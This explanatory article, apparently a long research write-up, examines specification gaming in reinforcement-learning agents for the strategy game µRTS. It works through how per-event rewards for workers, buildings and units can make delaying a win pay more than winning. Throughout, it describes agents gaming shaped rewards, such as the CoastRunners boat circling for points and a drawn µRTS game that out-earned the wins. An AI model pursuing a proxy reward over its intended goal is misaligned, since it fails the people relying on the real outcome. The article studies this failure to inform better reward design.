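# Specification gaming in real-time strategy agents rewarded for buildings, workers and units

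## What is a shaped reward, and why do strategy-game agents need one?

Real-time strategy (RTS) games are war simulations in which players act at the same time, gathering resources, constructing buildings, producing units and trying to destroy the opponent. Barriga Richards (2017) writes in *Search, Abstractions and Learning in Real-Time Strategy Games* that these games appeal to artificial intelligence researchers because they contain interesting sub-problems and because professional human players are available. Many RTS agents learn by trial and error, and at the start of training they win too rarely to learn from wins alone. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, such as harvesting a resource or producing a worker, a barracks or a combat unit, and these are called shaped rewards. They usually get learning started, but an agent can become very good at collecting them without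 becoming good at winning, which researchers call specification gaming.

### A game of µRTS

Much of the evidence on shaped rewards comes from µRTS (also written MicroRTS), a small, open-source RTS game that Santiago Ontañón developed for research. Two players compete on a grid, often 8×8 or 16×16 cells. On the standard 8×8 map, each player starts with one base and one worker. But *InnateCoder* (2025), a study of programs that play µRTS, describes a 64×64 map where each player starts with only a base holding five units of resources, and must use some of them to produce the first worker.

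Workers run the economy by harvesting resource cells and carrying the resources back to the base. A cell disappears once it is empty, according to the summary of the rules in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023). Workers also construct the two kinds of building. The base stores resources and produces more workers, and the barracks produces light, heavy and ranged combat units. Workers can fight too, but badly. According to *microPhantom* (2020), ranged units can attack from a distance, while all other units must be next to their target.

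Everything a player produces comes out of the same stock of resources, so buying one thing delays another. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes light units as the cheapest and fastest combat units. Ranged units are also cheap but die easily, while heavy units cost the most, move slowly and take long to produce. A barracks requires some saving, and one of the paper's training rewards counts a growing stock as progress toward a barracks until the stock reaches five resources.

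Heavy units beat light ones, light units beat ranged ones, and ranged units beat heavy ones, so no combat unit is best against everything. Under the rules in *Constrained optimization under uncertainty for decision-making problems* (2019), a player wins by destroying every enemy unit and building, and the game is a draw if neither side does so before a fixed time limit.

*Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (2025) describes the strategy of LightRush, a scripted bot that researchers use as a standard opponent in µRTS. The bot produces one worker, sends it to harvest, and constructs a barracks once it has enough resources. It then produces light units continuously and sends each one straight at the nearest enemy. Another bot, WorkerRush, builds no barracks. It keeps producing workers, sets one to harvest and sends all the others to attack. A player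 can therefore win µRTS with hardly any buildings, which matters when a designer decides to reward an agent for constructing them.

Stronger players mix the two plans. The best agent trained in *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) usually beats CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 µRTS competition, by harvesting with two workers while other workers rush the enemy base. After the base falls, the agent produces combat units from its barracks to finish the game.

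StarCraft II, the commercial RTS game that is the source of the rest of the evidence, takes far more computation to learn than µRTS. AlphaStar, the DeepMind agent that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, trained for 44 days on 3,072 cores of Google's machine-learning chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores. Huang and colleagues trained their µRTS agent in about 60 hours on a single machine with one graphics card. But StarCraft II is easier to control. Its research interface imitates the controls that people use, so an agent selects some workers and points them at a resource, and the game engine finds the path and repeats the trips. The µRTS agent has to order every step, harvest and return.

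### Policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning is the formal name for learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step the agent receives the state of the game, which in µRTS is a grid recording what stands on each cell, who owns it, how many hit points it has and what it is doing. The agent's policy, here a trained neural network, turns that state into probabilities over the possible actions, and the agent draws one. The game moves on and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over a game:

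$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the maximum length of the game, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward's weight for each step of delay. The expectation is an average over the games the policy might produce. Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a win worth +1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it comes at step 100 and less than 0.007 if it comes at step 500. If the agent is rewarded only for the result, discounting therefore favours a quick win over a slow one.

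The agents in the µRTS experiments learn by a policy gradient method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In its simplest form the method estimates how to change the network's parameters $\theta$ from the games that the agent has just played:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action $a_t$ it took in state $s_t$, and $G_t$ is the return from that step onward. Training makes an action more probable when a large return follows it. PPO refines this, for example by comparing each return with the usual return from that state, but it still depends on some games turning out better than others.

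### Why a reward for winning teaches so little

The obvious reward for a game is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It measures exactly what the designer wants, but it is a sparse reward, meaning one that comes rarely, here once a game.

An untrained policy acts roughly at random, and random play in µRTS rarely makes progress. Huang and Ontañón (2020) explain in *Action Guidance* that to produce combat units, an agent must learn to harvest resources, build a barracks, start production once it has enough resources, and move each finished unit out of the way so that it does not block the next. To win, the agent must then move the units across the map and destroy everything the opponent owns. If the policy chooses evenly among the six action types and four directions, a given unit steps in the right direction about once in 24 draws, and its next move may undo the step.

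The number of possible commands makes the search harder. In the µRTS interface, a single command names a unit, a type of action and the details of that action, such as where to move, what to produce or which cell to attack. Huang and colleagues put the number of such commands on a 16×16 map at about 50 million, although the factors they list multiply to roughly 116 million. Both figures overstate the number of distinct legal commands, because most combinations are illegal and the game ignores details that don't apply to the chosen action. But an RTS player also has to command all units at once. *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) treats a player's move as one choice for each unit, so ten units with five options each have 5¹⁰ joint moves, or nearly ten million.

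Designers can remove illegal commands before the policy chooses, a technique called invalid action masking. Huang and colleagues found it essential for an agent to learn the full game. Even with masking, the agent can still choose a legal but unhelpful command at every step, such as walking a worker into an empty corner.

Huang and Ontañón distinguish two difficulties with sparse rewards. The first is exploration, because the agent may spend most or all of its training without meeting the first reward. The second is credit assignment. If the agent wins after several hundred commands, the single +1 at the end makes the dozens of pointless moves a little more probable along with the well-timed barracks. Usually the agent doesn't win, and those games teach it little. If every game in a batch ends in a draw, every return $G_t$ is zero, and so is the estimated policy gradient. Defeats help only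 slightly more, because a sensible opening move in a lost game gets a negative return along with the blunders. In the µRTS tasks that Huang and Ontañón tried, agents with only the sparse reward mostly failed.

Some agents overcome this obstacle in other ways. AlphaStar, for example, learned a competent starting policy from replays of human games. An agent that starts with no examples needs some feedback on its progress before the game ends.

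### What the shaped reward pays for

A shaped reward gives the agent feedback during the game by rewarding steps toward a win. An agent playing at random can harvest resources, so it soon finds the reward for harvesting and learns to repeat the action. It can then use the resources to produce a worker or a barracks, which earns another reward. Together, these rewards guide the agent toward the distant win.

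Huang and colleagues trained their agents on a shaped reward and recorded the sparse reward only for reporting. Summing each reward over a game gives that game's shaped return and sparse return. The table compares their two rewards from 2021 with the game reward Leenders and colleagues used in 2026.

| Event | Sparse reward, 2021 | Shaped reward, 2021 | Shaped reward, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +1 | +10 | +10 |
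| Draw at the time limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Harvesting a resource | 0 | +1 | +0.3, and +0.3 for returning it |
| Producing a worker | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Constructing a building | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Producing a combat unit | 0 | +4 | +0.5 |
| Attacking | 0 | +1 | +0.6 |

These intermediate rewards are per-event, meaning the agent receives a fixed amount each time the event occurs, however many times it has occurred before. In both designs, the agent receives the reward when it gives the order, before the unit exists or the attack lands, so it gets the point for an attack even if the attack does no damage.

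Huang and colleagues chose the 2021 weights by hand, with very little tuning. They also avoided a very large reward for winning because large rewards are anecdotally bad for reinforcement learning algorithms, though one might seem a natural safeguard here. In their design, the reward for a win equals the reward for ten workers, or for two and a half combat units, before discounting.

A shaped reward is a proxy, a measured quantity that training maximises in place of the real goal. Harvesting and producing generally help a player win, and the proxy is good to that extent. But the training algorithm has no access to the reason an action is rewarded. Leenders and colleagues say their own intermediate terms "need not rank policies identically to win rate", so a policy with a higher shaped return than another may win less often.

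### When the payments become the goal

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Where the objective is a reward, researchers also call this reward hacking. The paper's example from the racing game CoastRunners comes from a 2016 post by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. The designers wanted an agent to steer a boat to the finish as fast as possible and added a shaped reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

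Krakovna and colleagues say that the shaping reward changed the optimal policy, so that the boat earned the most reward by circling. They make an exception for potential-based shaping, a restricted form of extra reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make matters worse, since it may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

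They also concede that no objective test separates an undesirable trick from a welcome surprise. This is a problem in an RTS game, where producing things is a normal part of winning. A boat going in circles is plainly not racing, but a player with three barracks might be wasting time or preparing a decisive attack, and the building count alone isn't enough to tell which.

An agent produces too much when it keeps making workers, barracks or combat units even though it could already defeat the opponent. This is the failure most like the circling boat's, but in µRTS it can't continue forever because resource cells run out and games have a time limit.

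An agent can also produce sensible things in the wrong order. For example, it might empty every resource cell on its side of the map before ordering its first light unit. For most of the game, it would have nothing to stop an early attack. Counting units at the end would not reveal this fault, because the agent's totals may match a good player's. Apart from discounting, it would also have received the same reward for them.

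An agent may produce too little because another reward was easier to collect, which is a fault in the reward function, or because it failed to learn the chain of steps that production requires. Low production alone therefore doesn't establish reward hacking. Under the 2021 weights, building a barracks gives a reward of 0.2, a fifth of the reward for harvesting a single resource. Most of a barracks' value to the agent comes from the +4 for each combat unit later produced there, so the agent has little incentive to build one until it has produced its first combat unit by chance.

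## When does paying for workers and buildings make it better to delay a win?

Once an agent can win, the same weights can make it produce too much, because a win ends the game and all further rewards for harvesting, producing and attacking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can collect more shaped reward from other useful behaviour than from winning, and under their 2021 weights, producing three combat units is enough to do so. They do not work out when delaying a win becomes the better choice, but simple algebra on their weights gives the answer.

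### The cost of waiting one step

Suppose an agent can win at once, for a reward $W$. Alternatively, it can earn $c$ per step for $k$ steps and then win. Waiting gives the larger return when

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k W > W$$

The first term is the discounted income from $k$ steps, and the second is the win, discounted because it comes $k$ steps later. Moving the second term to the right-hand side gives $W(1-\gamma^k)$ there. The factor $1-\gamma^k$ then cancels, which leaves

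$$c > (1-\gamma)W$$

With $W = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each step of delay takes 1% off the value of the win, so the agent gains by waiting if it earns more than the threshold of 0.1 per step. This treats one tick of the game clock as one step. The agent can break even by producing one worker every ten steps, harvesting one resource every ten steps, or producing one combat unit every 40 steps. If it earned only the building reward, it would have to start a building every two steps to break even.

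The condition does not depend on $k$, the length of the delay. If waiting ten steps at a steady income increases the agent's return, waiting 500 steps increases it more, as the returns below show.

| Income per step | Win now | Win after 10 steps | Win after 100 steps | Win after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 11.0 | 16.3 | 19.9 |

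In the last cell, the win contributes less than 0.1 of the 19.9, so after a delay that long, the return is almost the same whether or not the agent ever wins.

An agent can also get a steady reward from attacking, which uses no resources. An attack takes five ticks and the reward comes on the first, so a single unit that attacks continuously earns 0.2 per step, twice the threshold. Attacking normally brings the win closer because the targets die. But an enemy base with resources left can keep producing workers, and a much stronger agent could earn more by leaving the base standing and attacking the workers it produces.

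The threshold lets us compare reward designs. In 2020, Huang and Ontañón used weights of +5 for a win and +7 for a combat unit, so a single unit was worth more than winning. *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) kept its reward structure as close as possible to the 2021 weights. The table also includes the 2026 weights of Leenders and colleagues. Using $\gamma = 0.99$ for all three designs, it shows how often an agent would have to earn each reward for waiting to break even if it earned no other rewards.

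| | 2020 weights | 2021 weights | 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a win | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Break-even income per step | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One worker every | 20 steps | 10 steps | no reward |
| One combat unit every | 140 steps | 40 steps | 5 steps |
| One resource harvested and returned every | 40 steps | 10 steps | 6 steps |

Under the 2026 weights, production alone is unlikely to make it worthwhile to delay a win, but harvesting still could if several workers together bring in a resource every six steps.

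### If the win can slip away

The condition assumes that the win stays certain while the agent waits. Suppose instead that at each step there is a probability $h$ that the opponent recovers and wins, which costs the agent a penalty of size $L$. The condition becomes

$$c > (1-\gamma)W + \gamma h (W + L)$$

With the 2021 weights, the right-hand side is $0.1 + 19.8h$, so a 0.5% risk of losing per step roughly doubles it, from 0.1 to 0.2. Over 100 steps, that risk adds up to a 39% chance of losing, yet an agent earning 0.3 per step would still get a higher expected return by waiting.

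The risk of delaying a win depends on the opponent. When Huang and colleagues varied the opponents in training, 18 of their 24 parallel games were against CoacAI, and two each were against WorkerRush, LightRush and a bot that moves largely at random. An agent in a winning position against the random bot can wait with almost no risk, but it has good reason to finish the game if it is playing a rush bot.

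An agent that delays a win can also lose it to the time limit. Training games stopped after 2,000 ticks, and a draw earned nothing. The grid that the agent sees includes no clock, so the policy can't distinguish tick 500 from tick 1,900 if the board looks the same. It therefore can't collect rewards for as long as possible and then win just before the end, as a player that could see the clock would. If it keeps waiting, the game ends in a draw. Early in the game, discounting makes this loss almost negligible, because at tick 500 a win at tick 2,000 is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a point.

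Income rarely stays steady. If it is falling, the agent does best by waiting while income is above 0.1 and winning once it drops below. If income is going to rise, waiting can give a higher return even when the agent earns nothing at first. For example, an agent that spends 50 steps setting up, earns 0.3 per step for the next 100, and then wins would get a return of 13.7, compared with 10 for winning immediately. Workers and barracks produce this kind of growth, so an agent that is still expanding has more reason to wait than its current income suggests.

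### What a resource buys

Production also requires resources, so it matters how much reward the agent gets for each resource it spends. The table uses the 2021 rewards. Its prices are assumptions that fit Leenders and colleagues' ranking of the combat units by cost. The barracks price of five is also an assumption, based on the five-resource savings target in one of their training rewards.

| Purchase | Assumed price | Reward | Reward per resource spent |
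|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light or ranged unit | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy unit | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Barracks | 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The agent also earned +1 for each resource it harvested, regardless of how it later spent the resource. The exact prices matter little to the ranking. A combat unit earns more reward per resource than a worker as long as it costs less than four times as much, and a barracks would earn the least even if it cost one resource. The flat reward of +4 also favours cheap combat units over heavy ones, even when the opponent has many light units, which heavy units would beat.

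A barracks on its own is therefore a poor use of resources. It earns the agent 4.8 less reward than spending the same five resources on workers, which would earn 5. The agent can make up the difference by using the barracks to produce light units. Two resources earn 4 when spent on a light unit but only 2 when spent on two workers, so each light unit gains the agent 2, and the third puts it ahead.

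A second barracks is harder to justify. It costs as much as two and a half light units, which would have earned 10, the same as a win, and it brings in no extra resources. But if resources pile up faster than one barracks can use them, a second lets the agent spend the surplus sooner. If each barracks takes 80 steps to produce a unit, one barracks earns the agent 0.05 per step and two earn 0.1, exactly the break-even income. A third raises the income from combat units alone above break-even.

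An agent can therefore build too many barracks even though the reward for building them is close to zero. Removing the +0.2 would change very little, since the incentive comes from the +4 for each unit.

Resources run out eventually, but there may be enough to make a long delay worthwhile. *InnateCoder* describes a 32×32 map with twelve resource cells of 20 units each, where each player starts with another 20 units in its base. Suppose a player harvests half the cells, builds one barracks and spends the rest on light units. It would earn 120 for harvesting and 268 for 67 light units, a total equal to the reward for nearly 39 wins before discounting. Over 2,000 steps, this averages 0.19 per step, almost twice the threshold.

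### Wasteful spending and easy rewards

Shaped rewards can also distort play long before the agent is in a position to win. It may buy things that bring a reward but do nothing to help it win. Suppose an order earns $r$ now but lowers the probability of winning by $\Delta p$, and the result is $n$ steps away. A win and a loss differ by 20, so the order increases the expected return when

$$r > 20\,\gamma^n\,\Delta p$$

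If the game is about to end, producing a worker is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points. If the end is 100 steps away, that threshold rises to about 14 points. At 300 steps, the difference between a certain win and a certain loss has a discounted value of 0.98, less than the +1 for a single worker. For a combat unit, the difference falls below the reward at 161 steps. Games can easily last longer than this. Even an agent that Huang and Ontañón present as having learned to win quickly had not yet won at tick 440, though it was about to.

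The reward stops matching the goal of winning when the agent has enough workers or buildings but still earns the same reward for each additional one. Huang and Ontañón describe a similar problem in chess, where an agent rewarded for each piece it captures might learn to capture as many as possible and still lose the game.

Discounting also encourages an agent to take easy rewards first. At the start of a game, it can order a worker and receive +1 immediately. A combat unit earns +4, but the agent must first save for a barracks and build it. If it can't order a combat unit for 150 steps, that +4 is worth 0.89 now, less than the reward for a worker. So an agent can have a reason to keep ordering workers and put off the barracks, even though combat units bring more reward per resource.

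### Why not simply pay more for winning?

The threshold is proportional to the reward for winning. Raising that reward from 10 to 100 would raise the threshold from 0.1 to 1 per step, and an agent that could win immediately would have much less reason to wait.

Increasing the reward for winning helps far less when the win is a long way off. A win worth 100 that is 500 steps away adds only 0.66 to the return. It would have to be worth about 610 to match the reward for one combat unit ordered now. The agent also can't learn how to win from a larger reward until it has won a game.

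Increasing the discount factor makes distant wins count for more, but it also lowers the reward needed to offset a delay. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a win worth 10 that is 500 steps away adds 6.1 to the return instead of 0.07. The threshold also falls to 0.01 per step, so one worker every 100 steps is enough to offset the delay.

Very large rewards may also make learning harder. Huang and colleagues avoided them because of this anecdotal concern, and they suggest it may be why other researchers rescale or cap their rewards. Their experiments compared things like action masking, opponents and network architectures but did not test different rewards for winning, so this is weak evidence.

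A larger reward for winning could plausibly interfere with learning, though. PPO trains a value network to predict the return, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. If the reward for winning is ten times larger, a game whose result the network failed to predict can produce a penalty up to a hundred times larger. Huang and colleagues limit the combined size of each update to the policy and value networks, so a very large value error can shrink the policy's part of the update. They also rescale the learning signal within each batch of games, so a few very large win rewards would shrink the differences in signal between all other actions.

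### What the best policy does and what training finds

These calculations describe the policy with the highest expected return, but training may produce a different one. An agent that has never won may keep producing even when its income is well below 0.1 per step, because production is the only source of reward it has found. Another agent may learn an early rush that beats its training opponents and stop exploring before it discovers that a longer game would earn more. It would then win quickly even though its reward function favours delay.

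PPO also makes it hard to learn from distant rewards. In the version Huang and colleagues used, a reward that comes 50 steps after an action has a direct weight of about 0.05 in that action's learning signal, compared with 0.61 in the discounted return. The rest of its influence depends on the value network's predictions, which are unreliable early in training. A worker's +1 arrives immediately, so it does not have this problem.

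Experiments with Generals.io, an online strategy game, show that rewards with the same best policies can still produce different agents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses an earlier agent trained with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. That agent won 71.9% of its games against a version trained without shaping. In the 2026 paper's own comparison, with four training runs for each reward, the shaped runs led by an average of 150 Elo rating points after 24 hours. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, and the best run without shaping rated above two of the four shaped runs.

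More training can close such a gap because both rewards ultimately favour the same play. The 2021 µRTS weights don't guarantee this. When delaying a win earns more reward than winning promptly, an agent that gets better at maximising its reward may take longer to win or stop winning altogether.

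## What did agents paid for units and buildings do in small µRTS tasks?

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón trained agents on three µRTS tasks, rewarding some only for the goal of the task (a sparse reward) and others for steps along the way (a shaped reward). Only the agents with the shaped reward learned to produce combat units, but they put off production until they had harvested every resource. In a full game against a weak opponent, agents with a shaped reward won only slightly more often than they lost. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the agents had learned to maximise the shaped reward instead of the real goal, though some of the evidence fits weak play just as well.

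### Tasks, rewards and scores

All three tasks used a 10×10 map. In LearnToAttack, the agent must cross the map and attack an enemy base and a worker that stays still. In ProduceCombatUnits, it must harvest resources, build a barracks and produce combat units. In DefeatRandomEnemy, it plays the full game against a bot that acts at random but favors useful actions such as attacking and harvesting.

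| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| LearnToAttack | +1 for each valid attack | The sparse reward, plus the distance gained toward the enemy base |
| ProduceCombatUnits | +1 for each combat unit | +7 for each combat unit, +1 for each building, +1 for each resource harvested |
| DefeatRandomEnemy | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | +5 for a win, +7 for each combat unit, +1 for each worker, +0.2 for each building, +1 for each resource harvested, +1 for each valid attack, and 0.2 times the distance gained |

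The distance runs in a straight line from the enemy base to the agent's closest unit. Huang and Ontañón published the experiment as a preprint and as a workshop paper. The preprint includes a reward for returning resources to the base, which the workshop paper does not list, and some average scores differ between the two versions by a few hundredths.

In the first two tasks, an agent can earn the sparse reward many times in one game. Huang and Ontañón call it sparse because the agent has to complete a long series of actions before it earns anything. ProduceCombatUnits rewards units under both schemes and doesn't reward winning, so it can show how an agent produces units but not an agent choosing production over a win.

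Huang and Ontañón used PPO to train each type of agent, a small neural network, ten times on each task, with a different random seed and about 10 million steps for each run. They then scored every agent by the sparse reward, whichever reward it had learned from. They compared these agents with ones trained by their own method, action guidance, in which an agent learns only from the sparse reward but at first takes most of its actions from a second agent trained on the shaped reward.

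The table gives the preprint's averages, with the action guidance variant that scored best on each task.

| Task | Sparse reward only | Shaped reward | Action guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnToAttack (attacks) | 0.00 or 3.30 | 10.00 | 11.00 |
| ProduceCombatUnits (units) | 0.00 | 9.57 | 9.48 |
| DefeatRandomEnemy (result) | −0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.17 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |

### One missing attack

The two scores for the sparse reward in LearnToAttack come from two versions of training. Ten runs would average 3.30 if three learned to make 11 attacks and the other seven never attacked. The shaped reward was far more reliable, but agents trained on it averaged one attack fewer than those trained with action guidance.

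The maximum is probably 11 attacks, which is enough to destroy both targets. In standard µRTS, a base has ten hit points, a worker has one, and a worker's attack removes one. An agent that stops at ten may have destroyed the base and left the worker alone, possibly because the shaped reward guides it toward the base but doesn't help it find the worker.

Later results make this explanation doubtful. A developer with the username sgoodfriend trained three agents on what appears to be the same shaped reward, and published the results in *PPO Agent playing MicrortsAttackShapedReward-v1*. All three earned 19.2195 in every test game, after only 2 million training steps. In the training logs that Costa-huang published in *Costa-huang's workspace*, the agents in ten runs of LearnToAttack with action guidance each made 11 attacks and gained 8.2195 cells of distance, which add up to the same 19.2195.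 So an agent can apparently learn all 11 attacks from the shaped reward, and the missing attack in 2020 may have come from some detail of the training.

### Harvest everything, then produce

The ProduceCombatUnits task is the clearest example of why designers use shaped rewards. Agents with the shaped reward averaged 9.57 combat units, compared with 0.00 for agents with only the sparse reward.

The second figure is probably close to the most the map allows. Costa-huang's logs include ten runs of this task with action guidance. In the last logged game of each run, the agent constructed one building and earned the resource reward 40 times. Nine agents produced ten combat units and the other produced nine. If a barracks costs five resources and a light unit costs two, a barracks and ten light units cost 25, which an agent could pay with a starting stock of five and 20 harvested resources. The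 40 resource rewards would then be 20 for harvesting and 20 for returning, which suggests that the preprint lists the rewards correctly.

The shaped agents produced almost as many units as possible. Their mistake was to harvest all the resources before producing any combat units. Huang and Ontañón show one of these agents with three combat units at tick 1,410. An agent trained with action guidance harvested and produced at the same time, and had three at tick 890.

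In a real game, this delay would leave the agent vulnerable to an early attack. While it is still harvesting, it has only workers to defend itself, and each worker that fights stops bringing in resources. The agent can't quickly turn its saved resources into combat units, because it needs a barracks, which produces one unit at a time. If it loses its base and workers before it has a barracks, it can't use the saved resources at all.

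Even the agent with three units at tick 890 might be too slow. In DefeatRandomEnemy, on a map of the same size, one agent was about to win at tick 440. Its opponent was weak, but a competent player attacking with its workers could plausibly reach the enemy base at least as quickly. Both ProduceCombatUnits agents would have to rely mainly on their workers against such an attack.

Neither reward in ProduceCombatUnits depended on whether an agent was defended or survived, so neither gave the agents a reason to prepare for an attack. Huang and Ontañón call simultaneous harvesting and production more desirable because it resembles professional play and leaves the agent able to defend itself. These standards are sensible, but they come from the full game, which neither reward represents.

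The shaped reward did give the agents a reason to produce units early. Suppose an agent can already afford a combat unit. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordering it now instead of 50 decisions later increases the return by

$$7\,(1-0.99^{50}) \approx 2.8$$

The order uses a decision that the agent could have spent on harvesting, so it may delay the remaining harvesting rewards by one step. Those rewards total at most 40, and a one-step delay reduces their value by 1%, or at most 0.4. Building the barracks also takes a worker away from harvesting for a while, but the agent has to build it eventually. The agent would therefore probably have earned a higher shaped return by producing units as soon as it had the resources.

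The delay therefore seems more likely to be a habit the agents got stuck in than a successful exploitation of the reward. An agent playing randomly finds the harvesting reward long before it finds the reward for a combat unit, so it can become good at emptying the resource cells before it has ever built a barracks. When it later discovers production, it can add production to the end of what it already does. PPO improves a policy by small changes, and starting production much earlier would require changing several decisions together.

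Another result supports this explanation. Action guidance agents that took advice from a shaped-reward agent for most of their training also harvested everything first, even though their own reward counted only combat units. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the longer guidance biased how these agents did the task. If so, the shaped reward can change how an agent plays even when the agent never receives it, because it affects the games the agent learns from.

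### A full game that the agent did not finish

Of the three tasks, only DefeatRandomEnemy allows an agent to produce instead of winning. With its shaped reward, an agent that could win immediately would gain by waiting if it earned more than 0.05 per step.

Huang and Ontañón show an agent trained on this shaped reward that had learned to produce workers and combat units, construct buildings and attack the enemy, but had still not won at tick 6,000. Another agent, trained with action guidance, was about to win at tick 440. The same shaped reward guided it at first, but its own reward was based only on the result of the game.

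The shaped agents' average result of 0.08 means their wins exceeded their losses by 8 percentage points. They could have won 8% of their games and drawn the rest, or won 54% and lost 46%. One agent was still playing at tick 6,000, which makes it more likely that many games were draws, but a draw can come from excessive production, a failed attack or no plan.

All three possibilities occur in Costa-huang's logs. The logs cover ten runs of a variant of action guidance in which the agent trained on the shaped reward still chose about half the actions at the end of training. Of the ten last logged games, four were wins, five draws and one a loss. The table compares the wins with the only game in which the agent constructed any buildings. Its last row applies the workshop paper's weights to the logged totals, counting each resource reward as +1.

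| | Four wins | Draw with buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Workers produced | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Buildings constructed | 0 | 2 |
| Combat units produced | 0 | 5 |
| Resource rewards | 0 or 1 | 34 |
| Attacks | 15 or 16 | 0 |
| Shaped reward before discounting | 24 to 27 | 72 |

The agent in the drawn game never attacked, yet it collected at least two and a half times as much shaped reward as any of the winners. Designers who reward production should worry about this outcome. Discounting would change the totals, but the logs do not include the timing needed to calculate the discounted values. This was also only one game of ten, and the agents did not learn from the shaped reward alone.

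In each of the other four draws, the agent produced five workers but no buildings or combat units. Two agents attacked 14 and 18 times without winning, and the other two attacked once or not at all. More draws therefore resulted from failed or missing attacks than from excessive production.

The distance reward may also have had a loophole. If the agent loses as much for moving away from the enemy base as it gains for moving closer, its total gain can't exceed its starting distance, which is less than 13 cells on a 10×10 map. But the agent that attacked 18 times gained 23.6 cells in total, so the program must sometimes have rewarded an approach without later subtracting the retreat. This could happen, for example, if the program didn't subtract the increase in distance when the closest unit died. At 0.2 per cell, the agent earned 4.7 for its approaches, nearly as much as for a win.

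### Was the agent delaying, or unable to win?

The agent that had not won at tick 6,000 might have been delaying a win to collect more reward, or it might not have known how to win. The screenshot doesn't show which, but the supply of resources is a clue. In ProduceCombatUnits, the shaped agent had emptied the resource cells before tick 1,410. If the agent in DefeatRandomEnemy harvested at a similar pace, it would have run out of resources, both to harvest and to spend, long before tick 6,000.

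After that, the agent could earn little except by attacking, moving closer to the enemy base or winning. An agent good at maximising the shaped return would finish the game, unless the enemy kept producing workers for it to attack. The reward can explain why an agent would harvest and produce for the first one or two thousand ticks. If the game was still going at tick 6,000, a more likely explanation is that the agent had not learned to finish it.

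The shaped agents also differed from one another. Huang and Ontañón report that some learned to rush with workers while others concentrated on harvesting and producing units, but they do not say how many did each. They attribute these differences to the brittleness of reward shaping. They did not test that explanation, for instance by lowering the reward for combat units and checking whether more agents learned to rush. They also chose the images, describing the screenshots as typical and the ProduceCombatUnits videos as selected.

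The average scores give somewhat stronger evidence. If the spreads are standard deviations across the ten runs, the shaped agents' 0.08 is about 1.5 standard errors above zero, so these agents may not have won more often than they lost. The gap between 0.08 and action guidance's 0.52 is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But 0.52 was the best score among five variants of action guidance, and it depended on an extra rule that skipped training updates from games without reward. In the workshop paper, the same variant averaged 0.57 with this rule and 0.11 without it. So replacing the shaped reward with the result of the game was not enough to produce an agent that won reliably.

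The random opponent made the shaped reward look worse because a simple worker rush beats such an opponent, so nearly all the buildings and combat units that the shaped agents produced were unnecessary, though an agent might need them against a competent defender. The random opponent also made the shaped reward look better in one way. It rarely punished an agent for leaving itself undefended, so harvesting for a long time carried little risk.

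The controls also limited the agents, which could order only one unit at each decision. An agent with several workers and combat units had to leave most of them waiting, which made a large army harder to use. According to a later report, *Gym-microrts's V2 Benchmark*, agents trained with the first version of Gym-microrts could not compete with µRTS's built-in bots. That version skipped frames and did not let an agent command all its units in the same tick. The second version removed both restrictions, so researchers could test agents against opponents that build an army and attack.

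## Did more barracks and units bring more wins in the full µRTS game?

Extra production brought few extra wins, if any. When Huang and colleagues trained agents on the full game in 2021, some agents built more barracks, produced more combat units and harvested more than others. Those agents collected a much higher shaped return but won about as often. Agents trained with this reward could still play well, and one won 91% of its test games.

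### How the agents trained

The agents played on a 16×16 map and always started in the top left corner. Each trained for 300 million steps, in games that stopped after 2,000 ticks. Huang and colleagues began with a plain version of PPO that played only against CoacAI, then added masking, more varied opponents and different networks. In each setting, they trained four agents with different random seeds.

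From each group of four, the researchers picked the agent with the best sparse return and tested it in 100 games against each of 13 bots, 11 of which had entered µRTS competitions. Test games could last up to 4,000 ticks, twice the training limit. An agent that took 3,000 ticks to finish off a beaten opponent would draw in training but win in the test, so the published win rates partly hide slow play.

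### Two ways of giving orders

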